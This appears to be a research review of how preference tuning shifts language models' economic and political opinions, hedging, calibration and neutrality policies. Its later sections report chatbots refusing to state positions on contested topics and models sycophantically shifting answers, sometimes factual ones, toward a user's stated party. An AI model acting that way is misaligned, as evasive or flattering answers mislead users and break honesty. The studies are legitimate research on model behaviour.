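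Some of the extra certainty was justified. The larger Llama predicted the politicians' answers correctly 54.5% of the time before tuning and 83.9% after it, so it had become much better at using the 60 earlier answers. But certainty is a problem when a model stands in for a whole population. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) notes that tuned models tend to put high probability on particular answers, which makes their spread of answers less like people's. OpenAI's tuned model had the same problem in OpinionQA.

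### How a majority becomes near-certainty

Preference tuning can exaggerate the raters' opinions as well as copy them. In its standard form, it maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for straying from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the solution to this problem, which for two possible answers comes to

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(β × score gap),

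where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If 76% of raters prefer the claim that "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment, the score gap is about 1.15, as calculated earlier. The table shows how often a model that began evenly split would give the popular answer after tuning:

| β | 76% of raters prefer it | 55% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 91% | 60% |
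| 5 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 5, the 24% who side with the economists have almost no influence on its answers. Even a base model that gave the economists' answer 90% of the time would give the popular answer about 97% of the time after tuning at β = 5.

Training would reach this result if it ran to completion and the two answers differed only in their economics. Actual training stops earlier, and raters also care about clarity and tone. But the formula shows why a modest majority among raters could produce a very one-sided model.

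Experiments with deliberately slanted data show the same tendency. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. The groups differed by political party for 200 questions, by education for 156 and by religion for 104. The researchers trained three base models on datasets in which one group's answer appeared from 0% to 100% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points.

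On the questions that the training covered, the models' answers favored the better-represented group's views more often than the training data did. On other questions, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less. This amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. It was strong with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It was weakest with methods that ended by rewarding the better of several answers the model had just written.

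Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a lean they had trained into Llama. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed it, but DPO on balanced data hardly changed the model. To bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle with DPO, they needed data in which the other party's answers were a clear majority. So a developer who collects balanced preferences may still end up with whatever lean the earlier stages produced.

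These experiments give the best causal evidence on whether tuning favors particular groups of the public. Tuning can favor either side, depending on the data. The experiments can't show which side real raters favor, and their training sets contained only opinion questions, which are a tiny part of a commercial model's training data.

One-sided training may also damage a model's ability to imitate people it disagrees with. Dierking and colleagues took models that could answer well from either side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained them toward one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the opposite point of view, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched that view.

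This complicates the suggestion that a tuned model might give popular views by default and still answer like an economist when asked to. Strong enough tuning toward the popular answer might make the model give that answer even when asked to respond as an economist. The high scores in the panel study suggest that commercial tuning hasn't had nearly that strong an effect on answers about economics.

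### Why base models are hard to survey

In ordinary text, a question isn't always followed by an answer. Haller and colleagues needed the 60 examples because, when they asked base Llama models a yes-or-no question without them, usually neither "yes" nor "no" was among the ten most likely next words.

Including examples in the prompt can also cause problems. The base version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions in the main test, and the tuned version answered "no" to 1,156 of them. The base model sometimes said "yes" when the prompt contained fewer examples, so its uniform answers were partly due to the long questionnaire and probably had nothing to do with Swiss politics. Compared with the politicians, base OLMo underestimated support for the free market by 51.5 percentage points and support for redistribution by 70.3. Taken alone, the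 first result would make the model look socialist and the second would make it look libertarian.

In tuned models too, wording can affect answers more than content does. Haller's team asked the smaller tuned Llama whether innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures, and the more likely answer was "no". When the team changed the sentence's subject to "a person who has not committed any crime" and "fear" to "be anxious about", the more likely answer became "yes". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites a multilingual study by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied so much with the prompt that the researchers couldn't assess the models' bias.

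Averaging over many prompts helps, but it can make a model look moderate when it isn't, because a model that always picks option A will seem to have no preference once the options are shuffled. In the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, tuned models' answers after shuffling were less evenly split than base models' answers on some questions, but they were generally no closer to Americans' answers.

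Lerner and Yvon measured how well models predict the wording of different parties' programs and parliamentary speeches, rather than asking the models questions. The models predicted speeches by social democrats better than those by the far right. Tuning hardly changed this pattern. Across the eight groupings in the European Parliament, the scores of base and tuned versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

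One study concludes that instruction tuning hardly affects what it calls political fairness. That seems right for what it measured. But a speech can be predictable to a model because the model was trained on many like it, even if the model gives opposing opinions when asked. The finding therefore doesn't rule out a large change in those opinions.

### Economic opinions before and after tuning

The Swiss questionnaire included one statement about the free market and one about redistribution. The numbers below are a model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes, in percentage points:

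| | Free market, base | Free market, tuned | Redistribution, base | Redistribution, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.9 | −6.9 | +9.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.6 | +4.2 | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| OLMo 7B | −51.5 | −17.5 | −70.3 | −26.8 |

These results show no common shift to the left or the right. The smaller Llama became less likely to predict "yes" on both statements. OLMo became more likely to on both, as one would expect if a bias toward answering "no" were weakening. The larger Llama's predictions barely changed, and each figure has a standard error of almost four points. The models were also predicting what particular politicians would say, and those predictions could stay accurate even if tuning had greatly changed the models' own answers.

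In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring a model's own economic opinions at each stage. They tested a newer model, OLMo 3, as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in its final form. Their 239 statements came from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. To reduce the effect of wording, they put each statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversal, and combined each form with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

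At every stage of training, OLMo 3 leaned against free-market policies and budget cuts and toward a larger welfare state. The base model's opinions were weaker, and on two of the eight policy areas they weren't significantly different from neutral. On this evidence, the model had these economic leanings before preference tuning.

It is harder to tell whether tuning strengthened these views. Base models answer inconsistently, which pulls their average scores toward zero. If a base model opposed free-market policies with a score of −0.6 whenever it followed the question, but answered at random half the time, its average would be −0.3. Tuning that only made it follow the question every time would appear to double its opposition.

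Ceron and colleagues also used other models to classify samples of OLMo 3's training text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main body of pretraining text, 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning examples and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. Most documents were neutral, and only about 2% of the preference data leaned either way. On economic policy, support for welfare was stronger in both later datasets than in the pretraining text, but opposition to free markets was not significantly stronger in either.

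Across the eight policy areas, the positions in a dataset and those of the model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88. Each model's correlation is based on only eight points, and the researchers say it doesn't establish cause. A preference dataset contains both preferred and rejected answers, so counting its left-leaning text doesn't measure which side the training rewarded.

The two Qwen pairs in Lee and colleagues' test showed a clearer change, with errors shifting toward government intervention after tuning. This doesn't contradict the OLMo result, because predicting what a minimum-wage study found is a different task from endorsing a minimum wage, and the developers used different data. But because the results differ between families, neither justifies generalizing to tuned models as a whole.

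### What reward models prefer

Researchers can also examine the reward scores used to tune a model instead of the tuned model itself. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examines three open reward models trained on standard human preference datasets. The largest had 13 billion parameters, so the study covers an earlier generation of models.

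For one study, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. Three reward models all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, although these also differed in their training data.

To test whether human raters were the source of the left-leaning bias in reward models, Fulay and colleagues trained new ones without human preference data. They trained base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered common misconceptions, claims from Wikipedia, school science and simple everyday facts. They removed the political content they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. Left-leaning statements still scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations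 of model size and dataset.

One explanation is that false statements and right-leaning ones share some feature of style, such as more negations. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain it there, but not on the other three datasets. The base models could also have learned the association in pretraining, or GPT-3.5 might have written better statements for the left than for the right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a left-leaning reward model isn't proof of left-leaning raters.

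The lean varied by topic, and the published numbers are easy to misread. The regression has one general term for a right-leaning statement, which is −0.516 for the ordinary reward models, and an adjustment for each topic. The difference between the right-leaning and left-leaning scores on a topic is the sum of the two:

| | Ordinary models, topic term | Ordinary models, net | "Truthful" models, topic term | "Truthful" models, net |
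|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.125 | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Income inequality | +0.133 | −0.383 | −0.022 | −0.072 |
| Minimum wage | −0.083 | −0.599 | +0.036 | −0.014 |
| Labor unions | −0.153 | −0.669 | −0.182 | −0.232 |

On income inequality, the ordinary models' net score favors the left-leaning statement by a wide margin, even though the topic term is positive and, without the general term, would suggest a preference for the right-leaning one. Only taxation has a net score on the right. For the ordinary models, that score is uncertain. It is 0.125, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.12 if the errors on different topics are independent. Scores for the two kinds of model are on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable.

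None of this shows whether the reward models agree with economists. In a hypothetical pair, the left-leaning statement might be that a higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty, and the right-leaning one that it costs some workers their jobs. Both could be true. Economics professors divided almost evenly on raising the minimum wage in the survey that Klein cites, so a higher score for either statement wouldn't show that a reward model agrees or disagrees with the profession. On other topics, the economists' view may be the left-leaning statement, as on a carbon tax, or the right-leaning one, as on price gouging.

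A better test of the rater-error hypothesis would use pairs that set a popular mistake, whichever party it suits, against the economists' answer.

### Economic training data and other opinions

Changing a model's economic views can change much else about it. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. All the answers were in dry academic prose and covered only economics.

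Training the model on right-leaning economics moved its answers to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and training it on left-leaning economics moved them to the left. Even answers about food and vacations shifted a little, though answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. In response to open questions about various groups of people, 28% of the right-trained model's answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's.

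The model plausibly learned what sort of person writes such answers and then answered as that person. Fine-tuning on the musical tastes of a conservative country music fan, with no economics involved, produced extreme answers to the same questions 51% of the time. Putting five of the economics examples in the original model's prompt, without training, also moved its opinions in the expected direction, but not as far. The original model must therefore already have had these associations, and fine-tuning strengthened them.

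The balanced answers also moved the model to the right. The researchers infer that even balanced economics carries right-leaning associations relative to GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 could equally have started on the left and moved toward the middle. The results fit both explanations because the study measures every shift from GPT-4.1's own starting point.

This experiment suggests that training may be unable to change how much a model agrees with economists without also shifting its politics. A developer who used a few hundred market-friendly examples to correct a model's views on tariffs and price controls might also make it more conservative about crime. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers started from a model that OpenAI had already tuned and trained it on example answers instead of preferences.

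### Predicting what people do

In the largest comparison of matched pairs, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 base models and their tuned counterparts predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The games could last several rounds, and the models saw what had happened so far. The researchers compared the probability a model gave to each choice with what the person did.

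Base models predicted people's choices better than tuned models in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons. Tuned models more often predicted better in games played only once, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. In the one-shot games, their predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models predict how people ought to behave, which works in simple situations but fails when people start to retaliate or return favors.

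The study tested no beliefs about the economy, so it doesn't show that tuning turns a model from an ordinary person into an economist. How people bargain may not match their economic views, and a rational bargainer may be a protectionist. Tuned models also aren't always worse than base models at predicting people from their history. The tuned Llamas were better than their base versions at predicting Swiss politicians from their previous answers.

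### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have put the expert panel's questions to both the base and the tuned version of the same model. Gürdal and Torul tested only tuned models, all in the role of an economist. Osman's team and Ceron's team compared a model before and after tuning, but had no economists' answers as a benchmark. Lee and colleagues compared their Qwen pairs with the results of published research, but had no record of what the public believes about the same questions. Their test can show that Qwen's errors moved toward intervention, but not whether they moved toward mistakes common among the public.

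Suitable models exist for studying the effect of preference tuning. OLMo 3 is available both before and after its preference stage, so a researcher could use its checkpoints to see whether an answer about "Buy American" rules changed when the model was trained to copy examples or when it was trained on preferences.

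## Hedged answers and what they conceal

A chatbot asked whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs can avoid a firm answer in four ways. On a five-point scale, it can choose "uncertain", or "agree" where an economist would choose "strongly agree". In conversation, it can decline to discuss the question or explain both sides without choosing one. Researchers tend to call all of these hedging, but they mean different things. "Uncertain" describes the state of the evidence, while someone who explains both sides may be sure which is right. A model that avoids "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" can also still take a side on nearly every question.

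### Fewer strong answers, but fewer uncertain ones too

In the panel study, 13.1% of the experts' responses were "strongly agree", compared with 0.1% of the models' answers. Panelists could also decline to give an opinion, which they did 17.9% of the time, while the models had no such option. This table therefore leaves out the panelists without an opinion:

| Share of answers | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
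|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelists with an opinion | 16.0% | 40.6% | 25.6% | 14.1% | 3.8% |
| All 15 models | 0.1% | 59.9% | 12.5% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 15.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 64.2% | 19.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4% | 59.8% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0% | 52.9% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0% | 48.6% | 0.7% | 43.7% | 7.0% |

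The 15 models rarely chose "strongly agree", and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the uses, with about 12. But the models also chose "uncertain" only half as often as the economists did, and they took a side more often (87.5% of the time, against 74.4%). This is evidence against the idea that they hedge, especially since "uncertain" was the only option for a model that would otherwise have abstained.

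Gürdal and Torul attribute the missing "strongly agree" answers to preference tuning, which they think pushes models toward neutrality. But a push toward neutrality should make both ends of the scale rarer, and the models' shortage of "strongly agree" answers is much greater than their shortage of "strongly disagree" answers. Among panelists who agreed with a statement, 28% agreed strongly, compared with about 0.2% of the models' agreeing answers. Among those who disagreed, 21% disagreed strongly, compared with 10% of the models' disagreeing answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 chose "strongly disagree" more often than the panelists did.

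Some of the gap may come from the way the researchers asked. With the temperature at zero, a model gives only its most likely answer. Suppose that, for a certain kind of statement, 50% of economists agree, 30% strongly agree and 20% are uncertain, and a model assigns those same probabilities to the answers. It would answer "agree" every time, even though half of the economists chose something else. The models' low rate of "strongly agree" therefore needn't reflect reluctance, and their low rate of "uncertain" doesn't prove that they are more decisive than economists. Comparing the models' answers with the panel's most common answer to each statement would be fairer, but the study doesn't report how often each option was the most common.

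The study's appendix sorts the questions into four groups by how much the economists disagreed, which helps in interpreting each model's "uncertain" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 Chat chose "uncertain" more often as disagreement grew, as a careful economist might. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly ever chose it, even on the most divisive questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hedges the most overall, but at least some of its hedging is on questions where economists disagree.

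### Reading a position from the reasons

Gürdal and Torul also looked for stronger views in the one or two sentences each model wrote to justify its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote five sample justifications for each proposition, one for every answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Software then turned the samples and the models' justifications into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

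The researchers converted the five similarities into probabilities:

probability of answer *k* = e^(sₖ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(s₅/T)),

where sₖ is the similarity to sample *k* and T is a constant, which they set to 0.01. The inferred vote is the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by these probabilities.

With T that small, tiny differences in similarity have large effects. A difference of 0.01 multiplies the probability by e^(0.01/0.01), or about 2.7, and a difference of 0.03 multiplies it by 20. Here is an invented example, in which a slight rewording raises one of the five similarities by 0.02:

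| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Strongly agree | Inferred vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, original | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | |
| Probability | 7% | 18% | 7% | 50% | 18% | 3.5 |
| Similarity, reworded | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | |
| Probability | 3% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 62% | 4.3 |

The method assigns an average probability of 22.3% to "strongly agree" and 13.9% to "strongly disagree". From this, the researchers conclude that the models' reasons express much more conviction than their votes, and that tuning suppresses this conviction at the last step.

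The high figure for "strongly agree" may simply reflect the method's limited ability to tell the five answers apart. The average probabilities, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are 13.9%, 20.9%, 18.7%, 24.2% and 22.3%. If the method couldn't distinguish the answers at all, each would get around 20%. The results aren't pure noise, but they are close to that even split. A reason for agreeing and a reason for strongly agreeing may also differ by only an adverb, which is hard to detect with a measure of overall similarity.

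The inferred votes also match the economists' views much less well than the models' actual votes do:

| | Correlation with experts, votes | Correlation, reasons | Exact match, votes | Exact match, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.57 | 61.2% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 58.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 63.6% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.30 | 58.1% | 33.1% |

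The correlation fell for all 15 models. If the models had well-founded strong views that their votes only understated, the correlation should have risen, because the reasons would have restored the missing information about strength. Random error, by contrast, would lower the correlation. If error explained all of GPT-5.2's drop, only about 30% of the variation in its inferred votes would be signal, since (0.40/0.73)² ≈ 0.30.

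The models may really reach the economists' answers by reasoning that supports different ones. One could check the method against the panelists' own comments, which the Clark Center publishes alongside their votes. If the method couldn't recover an economist's vote from that economist's comment, its results for models would mean very little. The study doesn't report such a test. It does report that moderate changes to T leave the main findings intact, but this doesn't show that the method measures conviction.

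The researchers also acknowledge as a problem that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the samples and was one of the models under study. Its inferred votes differed from its actual votes by 0.63 points on average, the smallest gap of any model. The gap may be small only because Claude's reasons resemble the samples it wrote.

The study can't show whether preference tuning causes this hedging, because none of its 15 models is a base model. Tuning may be a cause, since the models in the matched pairs reacted more neutrally to politicians' posts after tuning. But evidence for that explanation would have to include a base model that readily chooses "strongly agree" and a tuned version that doesn't.

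### How confident models and economists are

Models' confidence ratings were also higher than economists', averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8. Gürdal and Torul treat a rating of 8 as a claim to be right 80% of the time, and count an answer as right if it matches the panel's most common answer.

| | Average confidence | Matches modal answer | Overconfidence, points | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
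| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 3.8 | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 6.0 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 61.4% | 12.1 | 0.128 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 20.2 | 0.206 |
| *Panelists* | 57.8% | 52.4% | 5.4 | 0.218 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 56.8% | 23.0 | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 38.9 | 0.391 |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and match rate in each group, and took the weighted average. By this measure, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists, though every model was overconfident on average.

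Judging the economists' confidence by how often they match the modal answer is unfair to them. A panelist who reports a confidence of 9 on a tariff question is sure of their own answer, not predicting that most of their colleagues will choose it too. The economists' match rate peaked at moderate confidence and fell at the top of the scale, which the researchers take as a sign that the most confident economists hold minority views. Some probably do, but a panelist who is very sure of a statement is also likely to choose "strongly agree", which counts as a miss whenever the modal answer is "agree".

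The same quirk may explain why the models were less likely to agree with more confident economists, which the researchers call the contrarian confidence effect. A model that never chooses "strongly agree" can't match an economist who does. For each extra point of confidence an economist reported, the models were on average 1.85 percentage points less likely to give the same answer.

A model can also have a low calibration error without its confidence being informative. The models matched the modal answer 57.8% of the time on average. A model that matched at that rate and reported a confidence of 6 out of 10 on every question would have an error of only 0.022, lower than that of any real model, but its confidence wouldn't help a user judge which answers were more likely to match.

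Only some models were reliably more confident when they were right. With each extra point of confidence, Grok 4 was about 12 percentage points more likely to match the panel, and GPT-5.1 was about 7 points more likely. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no reliable relationship. Haiku's ratings varied about as much as if it had alternated between two numbers. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest difference in average confidence, but it was only 0.57 points more confident when it matched the panel than when it didn't.

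Some models were less confident on questions that divided the economists. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points and Grok 4.1's by 0.7 points. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate but hedged very little. Its confidence was high, and it almost never answered "uncertain".

The researchers also found no significant relationship, for 12 of the 15 models, between stated confidence and how ambiguous the model's reasons were. They take this as evidence that confidence ratings don't come from the reasoning. But they measured ambiguity with the text-similarity method, and if that method is mostly noise, they would have found no relationship even if the ratings did come from the reasoning.

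### Taking no position in conversation

People seldom ask a chatbot to answer on a five-point scale, and a model that takes a side on a questionnaire may avoid taking one in conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) measured this across 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a simulated user described their own views. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer.

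GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified each reply as taking a position, stating one side as fact, or refusing. Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if the system declines to give its own view, even if it then describes each side at length. A balanced view counts as a position only if the system presents it as its own, for example by saying that it thinks both sides have merit.

| Replies counted as refusals | Abortion, user gave no views | Abortion, user described views | Climate change | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
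|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 0% | 1% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0% | 27% |

The pizza column covers only the first reply, before the user pressed for an answer. Liberal and conservative users also received refusals on abortion at different rates.

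Five of the six systems mostly avoided a position on abortion, but they clearly can take positions: all six gave firm answers about Nazism, and all but Gemma did so on climate change practically every time. Timoneda argues that developers weigh the risk of people quoting an answer as the company's opinion against the drawback of an unhelpful answer, and that a firm answer carries little risk when evidence or a settled moral norm supports it. That is plausible, but the audit observed only the systems' behavior, not the reasons for it. A system's behavior on one contested topic also doesn't predict its behavior on another very well. DeepSeek avoided most questions about abortion but usually took a position on Catalan independence, while Claude refused 96% of the time on that topic too.

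The exact percentages depend on distinguishing answers that take a position, such as "both sides have real merit", from answers that may be refusals, such as "there are serious arguments on both sides". The two judging models agreed 94% of the time, but a human coder's scores were within one point of theirs in only 78% of a sample of 700. Both judges were also among the six systems tested, although the main results held with either judge alone.

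How researchers score refusals matters even more. If refusals count as the midpoint of the scale, a model that almost never answers will look centrist. Grok 4.3's replies on abortion averaged 4.72 out of 10 when refusals counted as 5, which seems nearly neutral. But when users had described their views and Grok took a position, it leaned toward restricting abortion. Mistral's positions leaned toward legal abortion.

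A study of economic views could easily make the same mistake. If researchers asked chatbots the panel's questions in conversation and scored every reply that presented both sides as "uncertain", a chatbot that never took a position would have many near matches and seem to agree closely with economists.

The audit covered no economic topics, so it can't show whether the systems would give a firm answer about the benefits of a carbon tax, as they do on climate science, or survey opinions, as they do on abortion. The panel study can't show this either, because its prompt required the models to pick an answer.

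### What developers ask for

According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, and try to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. In training, Anthropic has rewarded answers that fit certain character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides, though the examples don't include taxes or trade.

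OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several legitimate views exist, refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and amplifying the user's viewpoint. On a contested question, this leaves only one fully acceptable kind of reply, a fair account of the main views that doesn't choose between them, which Timoneda would count as a refusal.

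Refusal rates therefore mean little without a definition of refusal. Anthropic reports rates of 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, while the audit found 92% for Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion. The models and topics differ, and so do the definitions. Anthropic's test counts a refusal when Claude declines to help with a request, and many of the requests are for things like a persuasive essay for one side, which Claude can write without giving an opinion.

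In the audit, Claude behaved roughly as its developer asks, but GPT-5.5 gave its own view on abortion in most replies, which OpenAI treats as bias. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, but this is a share of all responses, and most requests have nothing to do with politics. The audit also used OpenAI's API instead of the ChatGPT app, and its users pressed hard for an answer.

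Neither company puts balance above everything else. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is "epistemic cowardice" and violates its standards of honesty. It says Claude should be as confident as the evidence supports, even where official bodies disagree, and may differ from experts when it has good reason. Claude may also keep its opinions to itself. Together, these rules seem to let Claude decline to say whether a tariff is worth having, but not give vague answers about how it affects prices.

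OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. An older version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, asked for fair treatment of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". In economics, what counts as fair treatment depends a lot on whose viewpoints are included. Most members of the public but very few economists think that a ban on excessive prices during a market shock would serve the economy well, so a model could give that view half of its answer or a single sentence.

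### When balance is inaccurate

A balanced reply can be false. Nearly all the economists on the panel agreed that NAFTA had left the average American better off, so a chatbot that said they were split would be wrong. It would have been reasonable to say they were split on the panel's original question of whether robots and artificial intelligence would substantially raise long-term unemployment.

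About 51% of the economists surveyed thought that school vouchers would leave most students better off, about 6% disagreed, and 43% were uncertain or had no opinion. A reply that gave equal space to supporters and opponents would wrongly suggest two rival camps. "Uncertain" is a good answer to the question about vouchers, and a better one than "economists disagree."

Tests of political balance could reward such mistakes. Anthropic's test gives a model two requests from opposing sides and checks, among other things, whether the two replies offer similarly strong evidence. Suppose one request is for research showing that "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment, and the other is for research showing that they don't. If the evidence is stronger on one side, an accurate model will write a stronger reply for that side and lose points. It could score better by weakening that reply. The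 test also measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, but not how many experts hold those views. These problems matter less for questions about values, which evidence can't settle.

OpenAI's definition avoids this in principle because it calls for balance only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Most of the economists disagreed with the popular view on "Buy American" rules, but almost a third had no firm opinion, so reasonable people could decide either way on whether the popular view counts as legitimate.

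Trying to sound neither liberal nor conservative causes a different problem, because the economists' answer to a single question can match one party's, as it does on the 2009 stimulus. A model that gives that answer will sound partisan to someone who asks nothing else, and it could avoid this only by giving a vaguer answer.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests separating factual claims from value judgments instead of presenting two sides of everything. A chatbot asked about the steel and aluminum tariffs in the panel's poll could give the economists' answers on employment and prices, along with how divided they were. It could also explain that whether the gains would outweigh the losses depends partly on how much someone values a steelworker's job compared with cheaper cars.

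## Experiments that vary the user's stated politics

A chatbot's economic answers may also depend on who is asking. A model shows political sycophancy if, for example, it changes its answer about tariffs to suit a user who has mentioned being a conservative Republican. The change can take three forms, some more harmful than others.

A model can change its answer to suit a user's stated politics in three ways. It can change the values it expresses, telling a supporter of tariffs that steelworkers' jobs are worth higher prices and an opponent that they aren't. Economists can't prove either answer wrong. It can change its emphasis, telling the supporter mostly about reopened mills and the opponent mostly about the price of cars, while saying only true things to both. Or it can change a factual claim, telling the supporter that foreign exporters pay the tariff and the opponent that American buyers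 do, which misinforms at least one of them. Most experiments have measured changes in values, and a few have measured changes in emphasis. The closest test of a change in a factual claim is about the climate.

### One added sentence

The basic test dates to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022. According to *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that models tend to agree with the answer a user prefers, and provided evidence that preference tuning can make this worse.

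Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran a large version of the test on six models from five developers. They collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test, a short Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. They first asked every question without saying who was asking. Then they repeated both quizzes and the 500 poll questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, changing only how the asker introduced themselves. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another said "progressive Democrat" instead.

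For each poll question, they used opinion distance to see which party's respondents the model's answer was closer to. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| | No stated identity | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range for six models) | 70–77% | 85–93% | 14–43% |
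| Asker wants the Democratic answer, according to the models (average) | 75% | 87% | 19% |

When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 ended up furthest to the right. The progressive introduction moved the models about an eighth as much, with an average shift in opinion distance of 0.010 toward Democrats, compared with 0.081 toward Republicans for the conservative one.

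### Less lopsided than it looks

The eightfold difference is unreliable because it is a ratio whose denominator, the leftward shift, is close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four answers to each question instead of using one, that shift almost disappeared, which would make the ratio very large. The shares of questions are easier to interpret. By that measure, the progressive introduction moved models 10 to 17 percentage points, and the conservative one moved them 28 to 62.

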